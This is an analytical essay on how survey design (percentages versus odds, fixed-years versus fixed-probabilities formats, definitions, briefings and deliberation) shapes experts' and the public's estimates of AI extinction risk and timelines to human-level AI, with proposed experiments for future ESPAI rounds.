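Both estimates fell by almost six orders of magnitude. A comparable drop among AI researchers would reduce ESPAI's 5% to about 1 in 12 million.

We can't tell which change caused the drop, because the follow-up introduced the examples and the new format together. The examples may have reminded people how small probabilities can be. They may also have acted as anchors, since both medians are close to the 1 in 10 million given for the newborn. The format could also have had an effect, because people mostly see percentages for things that could well happen, such as rain or an election win, and odds for lotteries. The new format also lets people make a risk ten times smaller with one more keystroke.

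A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed separating the effect of the format from the effect of the examples by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds. A full version would have four groups, one for each combination of format and kind of example.

The use of medians may also explain part of the drop's size. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes Spencer Greenberg's 2017 surveys of Americans about extinction within 50 years, which offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people got identical wording, yet one had a median of 1% and the other 0.00001%. The means across his surveys stayed between 11% and 18%. This could happen if about half of people chose a tiny probability, about half chose 1% or more, and few chose anything in between.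 The median would then jump across the gap when a handful of people moved from one group to the other. If Karger and colleagues' answers had a similar gap, the median could have moved by several orders of magnitude when a moderate number of people changed their answers. A chart of all the answers would show this much better than two medians.

The lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range predictions, gave AI-caused extinction a median probability of 0.38%, about a fifth of the graduates' percentage estimate and more than 100,000 times the estimate they gave as odds. But the superforecasters had no record on questions like this one, and a percentage format may have influenced them too.

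In AI Impacts' 2025 FAQ, Grace wrote that she knew of only one observation of the effect, so no comparable result for AI researchers seems to have been available then. In the discussion of the 2023 announcement, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, who mostly had considered views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. This prediction is sensible, but ESPAI's respondents resemble the tournament's experts only in knowing a lot about AI, and most ESPAI respondents had no settled view on its long-run risks.

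The institute also said it had begun a project on forecasting low probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which describes the institute's plans after the tournament, explains why such forecasting is hard. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but they give it too much weight when asked to think about it. If so, asking respondents who are unfamiliar with the subject for the probability of extinction changes their estimate of it.

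### Grace's replies

In the FAQ, Grace considers whether people who answer 5% might mean something far smaller, and gives several reasons to doubt it.

Grace points out that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. The 2018 survey supports this. For extinction within 50 years, 34% of people typed 0, 19% typed 1, and only 5% typed anything in between. People who think a risk is tiny evidently do choose the lowest numbers. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for probabilities well below 1%, and she is right that this hardly affects the results. If 30% of respondents wrote 1% and meant zero, the mean would fall by 0.3 points and the median would not move.

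But this reply assumes that the respondent has a tiny number in mind and has to convert it. A respondent unfamiliar with the topic may have no number in mind and choose 5% as a default. When Karger and colleagues' survey asked graduates for a percentage, their median was 2%, not the 0% they would have given if they were converting 1 in 30 million.

Grace also argues that the rest of the distribution makes no sense if people who answered 5% meant less than 1%. Many people answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them were confused too, or if the true distribution had many answers above 10% and few around 5%. This is a strong argument against dividing every answer by the same factor. On the five-outcome question, one person in ten put at least 25% on the worst outcome, and it is hard to believe they meant "practically zero".

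The argument is weaker if only some respondents are making up their answers. Most of those who answered 10% or more might be reporting beliefs, while many of those who answered 5% might be choosing a small number that sounds respectable. The median depends heavily on the second group. It would fall below 5% if only about 8% of all respondents, or two in five of those who answered at least 5% but less than 10%, had meant something lower. The 38% who answered 10% or more would be unaffected, so that figure is better evidence of widespread concern than the median.

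She also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, people who had thought more about AI risk should give lower numbers, because they would have come across such examples. They give similar or somewhat higher numbers. The argument is less persuasive because the literature on AI risk is mostly about how AI systems might behave, not the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. People who were already alarmed are also more likely to read it. Still, the finding suggests that researchers with settled views would not drop to 1 in 30 million after seeing a list of examples, though it is little evidence about everyone else.

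Finally, Grace reasonably notes that the low answers may be no more reliable than the usual ones, even if the effect is real and widespread. But if a change of format can move a group's answer from 2% to 1 in 30 million, the group probably had no estimate to report. Whether this is true of AI researchers is an open question.

### Comparing response formats

Every question format gives unsure respondents some hint about what a normal answer looks like. The hints differ, so a survey designer can choose the format with the least harmful hint or use several formats and compare the results.

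| Format | What an unsure respondent may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage in a box | Write 5% or 50% | Few people use numbers between 0 and 1 |
| Ranges to choose from | Pick one near the middle | The lowest range hides differences between small risks |
| "1 in X" | Add zeros, or stay close to an example | Many people find odds hard to compare |
| Logarithmic scale | Pick the middle | The middle depends on where the scale ends |
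| Comparison with known risks | Stay close to the first comparison | It takes several questions |
| Lowest and highest plausible value | Give a wide range | It produces no single headline figure |

Questions that offer a choice of ranges are quick to answer but record small risks badly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted ESPAI's first single-number question for the audience of a talk at Harvard. They offered seven ranges, the lowest of which was "Under 5%", and for some calculations they counted everyone in it as 2.5%. That range doesn't distinguish a risk of 4% from one in a billion, and 42% of respondents to ESPAI's five-outcome question would have fallen into it.

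Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, the middle option. We can't attribute this to the format, because respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But the result would be difficult to interpret even with a more typical audience, since the middle range was labeled "roughly a coin flip" and would have attracted people who had no idea how likely extinction was.

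The labels on answer options can distort answers more than the ranges themselves. In Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley's survey of 2,073 people in four countries, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "no chance, almost no chance". In that survey, 24% of people put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey, where people typed a percentage.

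A logarithmic scale gives as much space to the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as to the difference between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. This makes small risks easy to report, but it also moves the midpoint. On a scale from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million, the midpoint is about 1 in 4,500, or 0.02%. If the scale stops at 1 in 1,000, the midpoint is about 1 in 45, or 2%. A designer could shift the answers of unsure respondents a hundredfold by changing the end of the scale. Surveys can test for this by giving random halves of the sample different end points, since people with settled views should answer the same way on either scale, provided their answers fit on the shorter one.

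In 2000, the medical researchers Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues tested a compromise, a scale from 0 to 100% with a magnifying glass drawn over the part below 1%. Respondents can mark a very small risk in the magnified part and use the rest as an ordinary percentage scale.

Surveys can use comparisons instead of asking for numbers. Respondents say whether AI-caused extinction this century is more or less likely than, say, a fair coin landing on heads ten times in a row (about 1 in 1,000), and their answer determines whether the next comparison is with a more or less likely event. People without a view will probably end up near the starting point, so survey designers should choose it at random for each respondent. If those who start at 1 in 10 finish far above those who start at 1 in 100,000, the difference shows how much the starting point affected the average answer. Coins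 and dice make better comparisons than lightning strikes or plane crashes, whose frequency people often misjudge.

Asking respondents to write their own range is the most direct way to find out whether a number represents a firm opinion. Pamela Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari used a version of this in an American survey of older people. They asked for the chance of developing dementia and then whether the answer was exact, and many respondents preferred to give a range. ESPAI records 5% both for an AI researcher who would write "5%, and between 4% and 8%" and for one who would write "5%, and between 0.001% and 40%", although the first has a firmer opinion.

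The next round of ESPAI should probably keep the percentage box for half of the sample, so that the results remain comparable with earlier years, and give the other half a logarithmic scale. Everyone would then state the lowest and highest values they find plausible. With about 1,300 people in each half, a difference of 4 percentage points in the share putting the risk below 1% would be large enough to distinguish from chance. An effect close to the size of the one among college graduates would be obvious. Splitting the results by how much people had thought about extinction would show whether the effect was confined to unfamiliar respondents.

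## Asking when AI will reach human level

A forecast of when something will happen combines a date with a probability, and the survey designer has to supply one of the two. In the fixed-years format, respondents estimate how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they estimate in how many years HLMI will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. AI Impacts randomly assigns each ESPAI respondent one format and uses it for every timing question.

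Someone with a settled forecast should give compatible answers in either format. If she thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, she will answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance. As a group, ESPAI respondents were far less consistent. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, while the fixed-probabilities answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

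Those two figures come from fitted curves, but the difference is just as plain in the raw answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median raw answers for each format.

| Fixed years: chance of HLMI | Median answer | Fixed probabilities: time until HLMI is | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10% | 10% likely | 5 years |
| Within 20 years | 30% | 50% likely | 20 years |
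| Within 40 years | 50% | 90% likely | 50 years |

The fixed-years format doubled the time to a 10% chance, from 5 years to 10, and the time to a 50% chance, from 20 years to 40.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, called the question formats "logically equivalent" but found that they produced different answers on every timing question in the 2016 survey. In that year's regression, the fixed-probabilities format shortened HLMI forecasts by about 29%. In 2019 it shortened them by 43%. Zhang and colleagues report that figure as 57%, but their coefficient of −0.570 is on a logarithmic scale, and e to the power −0.570 is 0.57, so the forecasts were 57% as long. They warn that none of their regression results would survive a correction for testing many variables at once. Still, the format shortened forecasts in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, so the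 effect is very unlikely to be chance.

### How the format could change the answer

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust it too little. Both formats start with their lowest value. A respondent without a forecast who sees "within 10 years" first may write a small percentage, because ten years feels soon, and then raise it cautiously for 20 and 40 years. A respondent who sees "10% likely" first may write a small number of years and then add to it cautiously for 50% and 90%. Because low percentages imply that HLMI is far off and low numbers of years imply that it is close, anchoring would make forecasts later in the first format than in the second, as they are in ESPAI.

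The supplied numbers may also tell respondents what the researchers consider reasonable. A list that ends at 40 years suggests that 40 years is a long time for this question. A request for the year when HLMI will be 90% likely suggests that it will become nearly certain at some point. Respondents can write "never", but they have to reject the question's premise to do so. (Partition dependence probably isn't the cause, since equal shares for the four periods would give 25%, 50% and 75%, which are higher than the actual answers.)

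Survey designers could test for anchoring by reversing the order, so that some respondents start with 40 years or 90%. If the first answer sets the level for the others, the gap between formats should shrink or reverse. They could also replace 10, 20 and 40 years with 20, 40 and 80. People with a forecast would raise their percentages to match, but people without one might write 10%, 30% and 50% again. In ESPAI, the HLMI question stops at 40 years and the other timing questions stop at 50, because of a mistake in an earlier round that AI Impacts kept for comparison. But no group saw the HLMI question with 50 years, so this accidental difference can't show whether the choice of years affects answers.

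Nobody has established which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts combines them. The published date therefore depends partly on how many people saw each format. Changes between rounds are more trustworthy, because the mix of formats stays about the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37.

### All tasks and all occupations

Some respondents forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of HLMI. The combined forecasts differ by decades in every round.

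| 50% chance of | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Both definitions also include an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, so slow-moving firms and regulators shouldn't explain the gap.

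Question format and definition can together change the answer greatly. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance within 20 years, while in the fixed-years format, the median chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) over the same period was 2%.

One explanation is that "task" and "occupation" bring different things to mind. A machine learning researcher may think of a "task" as something like a benchmark, with a clear input and a score. "Occupation" suggests a person who deals with awkward customers, notices when something is wrong and takes the blame for mistakes. Respondents would then be forecasting two different events, regardless of how the survey defined the terms.

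The preceding questions differ too. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated when machines would be able to do it. Someone who has just written "150 years" for that occupation can hardly write "30 years" for all occupations. People who forecast HLMI were not first reminded of an occupation that might take so long to automate.

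These questions may also have influenced answers by unpacking, or breaking a whole into its parts. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994 that people find an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen. FAOL fails to arrive if any occupation can't be automated, so listing difficult occupations makes failure seem more likely. The resulting forecast may even be more careful. If ten occupations each have a 90% chance of being automatable by some date, and the chances are independent, the chance for all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But the chances surely aren't independent, since a system that could replace surgeons and AI researchers could probably replace most other people.

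Finally, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A war or a ban on AI research could delay FAOL, but that possibility is unlikely to explain much of the gap. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published curves, the probability of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when the probability of HLMI is slightly above 50%. For the instruction alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to believe there was about a 60% chance that some disaster or ban would delay full automation past 2051.

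ESPAI can't separate these explanations, because everyone who got the FAOL definition also got the occupation questions and no instruction about science. In 2023, the forecast dates for a 50% chance of automation were later for both surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI, although HLMI includes every task in those jobs. The gap therefore appears even for single occupations, so the question about the last occupation to be automated can't be its only cause. Anyone with the public data could also check how many respondents gave the same date for that last occupation and for FAOL.

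A new survey could separate the explanations by randomly assigning respondents to eight groups. Half would read about tasks and half about occupations. Within each half, the survey would independently vary whether the occupation questions came first and whether the instruction appeared. The HLMI and FAOL questions drew 2,488 usable answers in 2023, and the same number would put more than 1,200 people on each side of all three comparisons.

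ESPAI also estimates the timing of human-level AI in a third way, using respondents' knowledge of their own area of AI. It asks how long they have worked in the area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. An area that covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another 15 at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the HLMI date, because progress in speech recognition or reinforcement learning may be a poor guide to when machines will be able to do everything.

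### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, but the published forecast is a single curve. AI Impacts produces it in two steps. It first fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a flexible family of curves with two adjustable numbers, *k* for the shape and *θ* for the scale. If *F*(*t*) is the curve's probability that HLMI has arrived by year *t*, and the person gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for years *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the software picks the *k* and *θ* that minimize

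(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

It then averages the heights of everybody's curves in each year. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found a very poor fit for more than 15% of the responses, often because the curve matched two answers and missed the third. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski switched to curves that matched all three answers exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

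The method of combining the curves matters much more. Suppose three people's curves are at 5%, 20% and 95% in 2050. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%. With ESPAI's data, the median is lower than the mean at first and higher later, so its curve is steeper and looks more certain. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
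|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL date of 2110 is from Adamczewski's rerun, and differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The mean probability of FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of respondents expect FAOL to take many centuries or never happen. Most individual curves pass 80% long before then, and 2843 is not anyone's considered forecast. For 2080 and 2100, the individual curves cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average of about 50% represents few respondents' views.

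The FAOL date also depends on extrapolation. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, the longest period offered. Most people in that group therefore never said when the chance would reach 50%, and the date had to be estimated from curves fitted to their answers. A survey designer could avoid this by showing each respondent their fitted curve and letting them correct it.

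Adamczewski pooled HLMI and FAOL partly because readers were choosing between them. Of seven articles that cited either result, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Pooling makes it harder to cite only one result, but it also hides the difference between the two dates, which is the best evidence that the wording matters. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the question undefined or unstable. The separate dates are more useful than the pooled one for judging the survey.

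### How much of this comes from unfamiliarity

Comparing respondents by prior thought would help here, as it would with the extinction questions. ESPAI includes a question on how much thought respondents have given to when HLMI will arrive. In 2016, 33% answered "very little" or "a little", and 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal". But Grace and colleagues' 2023 breakdowns by prior thought cover the effects of AI, not the timing forecasts.

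Unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation. The format affects forecasts of narrow tasks and single occupations as well as HLMI. For retail salespeople, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043, while only about 15% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point in 2043 or later. Unfamiliarity could still contribute to this gap, since few machine learning researchers are experts on retail. But the two formats also gave different results in earlier forecasting research cited in the 2016 survey paper.

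On the other hand, respondents seem to pay little attention to differences that should matter. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave newly contacted researchers an easier definition, in which machines only have to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This should have produced an earlier forecast, but the 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the stricter 2016 definition when the team analyzed both surveys in the same way. Researchers may have come to expect slower progress between the two surveys, which would have hidden the effect of the easier definition, but respondents may also have been answering a vague question about "human-level AI" both times.

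Questions that ask for a percentage may draw more guesses than questions that ask for a year. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a survey in which AI researchers guessed their colleagues' median forecast of when an AI system will have subjective experience. Those asked for the probability by 2034 gave a median of 50%, when the true figure was 25%. Those asked for the year with a 50% chance gave a median of 2050, which was correct. The first group may have used 50% to mean "no idea", though the paper doesn't establish whether the format was responsible. In ESPAI, using 50% this way would raise the fixed-years percentages and make HLMI look closer, so it can't explain why that format gives later dates.

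The nearest evidence on people who forecast often does not test the two formats. Epoch AI reports how 421 people, mostly followers of a newsletter about AI, predicted the field's progress during 2025. The survey gave the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies as $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was already $6.4 billion. Respondents' median forecast for the end of the year was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated figure could account for roughly 40% of the error, even among people who follow AI closely. But it is sensible to use a figure that a survey presents as fact, so this differs from being swayed by an arbitrary list of years.

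The public ESPAI data allow a direct test without fitted curves, based on whether each respondent gave HLMI at least a 50% chance within 20 years. Fixed-years respondents answered this directly, and fixed-probabilities respondents answered it by naming the year for 50%. One can then compare the difference between formats among people who had thought a lot about timing with the difference among people who had thought little. About 1,700 people forecast HLMI in 2023. Suppose a third of them had thought little and 40% had thought a lot, as in 2016. If the formats differed by 20 percentage points in one group and 30 in the other, the gap between groups would be hard to distinguish from chance, but a gap between 15 and 30 would be fairly clear.

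A larger effect among unfamiliar respondents would suggest that many of them had no forecast to report. An equal effect would be harder to interpret, because thinking about HLMI may not be enough to give anyone a stable date, or the question format may distort how people report even a considered view.

### The 2023 milestones by December 2026

Some of the narrower milestones that respondents forecast in 2023 have become feasible earlier than predicted, though that judgment depends on the exact wording. A milestone counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to, and several also require the AI to work without further human input.

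| Milestone | 2023 forecast of a 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments, from a specification and without more human input | By 2028 | Almost certainly feasible |
| Solve one of a list of long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without more human input | After 2047 | Achieved |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish, and also come up with the theorems | In the 2040s | Proofs achieved, choice of theorems less clear |
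| Run a machine learning study from a one-sentence question and write a paper that a leading conference could accept | After 2033 | Unclear |

The forecast for long-standing mathematical problems was about two decades too late. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and had withdrawn three of the manuscripts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI", the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, a procedure very close to the milestone's. In November, according to the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts, OpenAI released an AI solution to a famous question about linear programming from the mathematician Steve Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century.

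The milestone on publishable theorems is harder to judge, because its wording requires the AI to come up with the problems itself, and OpenAI supplied them. For the machine learning paper, Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 that agents had done all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that the original researchers rejected both results. Stronger models have come out since. For the payment website, the evaluator METR found in November 2026 that public models could complete about half of a set of mostly software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

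A forecast that puts 50% of its probability after 2047 still leaves some for 2026, so one early success doesn't prove it wrong. Scoring many milestones together is fairer. Zhang and colleagues did this for the 2016 survey, whose respondents expected about 3.9 milestones to be achieved by the start of 2022. Two were, a difference that chance could explain. Yet some individual dates were far off. Respondents put a 50% chance on AI mastering a set of Atari games by late 2033, but in March 2020 DeepMind announced a system that beat the human benchmark.

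Unstable answers are better evidence of non-attitudes than inaccurate ones. Someone with a firm but mistaken opinion may give a badly wrong date, but it would be much the same in either question format. A respondent who writes "10 years" for every milestone will sometimes be right without having an opinion. About 250 people forecast each milestone in 2023, so the public data should show whether changing the format also doubled the predicted time until a famous problem is solved.

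## Informing respondents before they answer

Careful wording can limit how much a questionnaire influences respondents who have never considered its subject, but it doesn't make them more familiar with it. Designers can reduce this unfamiliarity by explaining the questions better, supplying arguments, or giving respondents time to discuss them. The more of this a survey does, the fewer people will agree to take part, and the less their answers will show what researchers in general think today.

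### Testing questions and defining terms

The easiest step is to test the questions before the survey opens. AI Impacts tested the new questions for ESPAI 2023 aloud in several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others. Grace and colleagues suspect from this testing that some people imagine physical work when they read about "occupations" but not when they read about "tasks". Others may take full automation of labor to mean that employers have adopted the machines, although the question's wording excludes adoption.

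A handful of testers will catch only common misunderstandings. If a question confuses a share *p* of people, the chance that at least one of *n* testers is confused is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With six testers, the chance that at least one encounters a problem is 74% if it affects one person in five, but only 47% if it affects one in ten. With 15 testers, the chance for the rarer problem rises to 79%. For a question about extinction, some testers should be people who have never thought about the subject, because someone who knows the arguments will fill gaps in the wording without noticing.

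Testing a survey scale on even six experts can be useful. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried out a scale of harm on six experts and in response raised its threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year.

Definitions help respondents understand what they are forecasting, but a careless definition can suggest the answer. Field's glossary defines instrumental convergence as "the tendency" of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, which a skeptic would call a hypothesis. Saeri and colleagues defined "dangerous capabilities" partly as capabilities that increase an AI system's potential to cause mass harm, then asked experts how much harm to expect from them. A more neutral definition would list the capabilities, such as deception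 and weapons development, and let respondents judge the harm.

### The missing mechanism

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in ESPAI 2023 and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasized "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism." He also found the scenarios unclear about what the AI could do and when. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. That is a good reason to ask about extinction, but it doesn't explain why the question should omit the mechanism.

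A better defense is that a question naming no mechanism covers every route to extinction, including those nobody has thought of yet. Naming a mechanism would have narrowed the question and probably raised respondents' estimates, as naming loss of control seems to have done.

Still, van Erven has identified a real problem for respondents unfamiliar with AI risk. Someone who can't think of any way AI could kill everyone may write 0% for that reason, or 5% because they don't feel able to rule it out. If two people both write 10%, one may be imagining an engineered virus and the other a machine takeover.

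The simplest solution is to ask respondents "How would this most likely happen?" after they give their estimate, and to accept "I can't think of a way" as an answer. If they can't go back and change their estimate, the follow-up can't influence it. The question would also partly address a complaint from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the ESPAI questions and declined to take part. He doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis, and ESPAI doesn't ask them to justify their predictions.

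A survey can also describe the circumstances of a risk without describing the disaster. Saeri and colleagues asked for estimates in two scenarios, one where governments and companies continue as they are and one where they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years was 21.5% in the first scenario and 12% in the second. The team kept both descriptions short because a detail such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored people's answers. They acknowledge that, as a result, experts may have imagined quite different policies.

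### The trouble with supplying arguments

A survey that supplies arguments no longer measures what researchers think. It measures what they would think after reading those arguments.

Researchers' current opinions, however poorly informed, are the ones to use for predicting whether they will sign an open letter or refuse to work on a project, because they will act on those opinions. Opinions formed after reading background material are better evidence about the size of the risk, provided that the material was sound. A headline about what "AI researchers believe" should only report current opinions, since the thousands of researchers outside the survey haven't read the material.

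Somebody also has to choose the material, and it is hard to say what would be balanced. Field mentions one computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99% and another who puts it at effectively zero. Giving their arguments equal space may suggest that the truth lies in the middle, but favoring one side requires a judgment about who is right, which is the question respondents were supposed to answer.

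To test whether who writes a briefing affects respondents' answers, researchers could have two teams with opposing views each write one they consider balanced, then show each briefing to a random half of respondents. A large difference between the two groups' answers would show that it does. A small difference would be reassuring, though both teams could still have missed the same thing.

### A short reading and a public talk

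Field tried giving participants arguments in a small study. They rated nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned texts, which took less than five minutes, and rated the statements again. One text was Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem. Another was "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about technologies other than AI. A third was a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, served as a baseline.

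Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that the experts' worldviews were hard to change.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Of the 111 participants, 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. If each person's two ratings of a statement correlated at 0.8, comparing everyone who read a warning with those who read the *WIRED* article would have a margin of error of about 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, so Field could easily have missed an effect that closed a fifth of that gap. Participants may also have repeated their first answers to seem consistent.

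Kestin and Soares found a clear change, but with a weaker design. In March 2026 they surveyed the audience at a Harvard event before and after Soares gave a 13-minute talk about a book he had co-written. Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

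| Prior familiarity | People | Gave a higher answer afterwards | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares had no control group, but random wavering is unlikely to explain the first row, where nine of the 15 newcomers moved up and none moved down. If moves up and down had been equally likely, the chance of all nine moving up would have been about 1 in 500.

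A control group would have helped rule out other explanations. People who have just listened to an author for an hour may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. The audience had also chosen to come, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, so we can't tell how a skeptical machine learning researcher would have reacted.

Before the talk at Harvard, familiar and unfamiliar people gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar people gave higher estimates than the better-informed people in the room, so they had not simply adopted those people's views. In ESPAI, by contrast, people who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought little. The Harvard newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A survey that gave unfamiliar researchers one persuasive briefing could similarly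 get confident answers that depend mostly on the briefing.

### Deliberative Polling

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed Deliberative Polling in 1988 as a way to find out what the public would think if it were better informed. A random sample first answers a questionnaire. The organizers then invite these people to a meeting, usually a weekend long, and send them briefing material checked by advisers with opposing views. Participants talk in small groups led by trained moderators and question experts from different sides. They then answer the same questionnaire in private. They don't have to agree, so there is less pressure to conform.

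Two comparisons make the results easier to interpret. Because people answer the first questionnaire before deciding whether to attend, the organizers can check how those who came differ from those who stayed away. In the full design, a separate random group also answers both questionnaires without attending. If *A* is the average answer among attendees and *C* the average in this control group, the effect of the event is

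(*A* after − *A* before) − (*C* after − *C* before)

More than 500 voters attended America in One Room, a 2019 event near Dallas, and over 800 others served as controls. Subtracting the control group's change in answers from the attendees' change removes the effects of the news and of answering the same question twice.

The control group doesn't show which part of the event changed people's minds. Some participants would have to get only the briefing, and others only the discussion, to find that out. The control group also doesn't show that the briefing was fair, which still depends on the advisers.

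The method would suit AI researchers in most respects, since a large conference's author list is a good sampling frame and researchers are used to reading papers critically. But it would be hard to persuade a random sample of them to give up a weekend.

### When discussion doesn't bring agreement

Months of discussion can leave people about as far apart as they started. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in a 2023 report by Karger and colleagues, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 making forecasts and debating them. The organizers rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading each other. Participants wrote millions of words, yet the report describes "minimal convergence of beliefs", with the largest disagreement about AI. At the end, the experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 3%, roughly eight times the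 superforecasters' 0.38%.

This is some evidence that people who have carefully considered a question give stable answers, unlike the newcomers at Harvard. It also suggests that discussion doesn't reliably produce a single informed opinion. Researchers who studied the subject might split into two camps, and the survey's median would then depend on how many were in each.

In 2023, the organizers followed up with 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, choosing them because they disagreed. This format is good for finding out why people disagree, but 22 hand-picked participants can't represent a field.

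Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity keeps people from deferring to famous colleagues. In September 2025, the team asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the previous round's ratings, along with comments, and could change their answers. The form contained their earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

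Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance, so few can have been unfamiliar with the subject in general. They rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all participants chose three top concerns from the full list, but 20th in the severity ratings by people who knew about it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own areas may have stood out for other reasons, though "concern" may also cover things the severity scale didn't measure.

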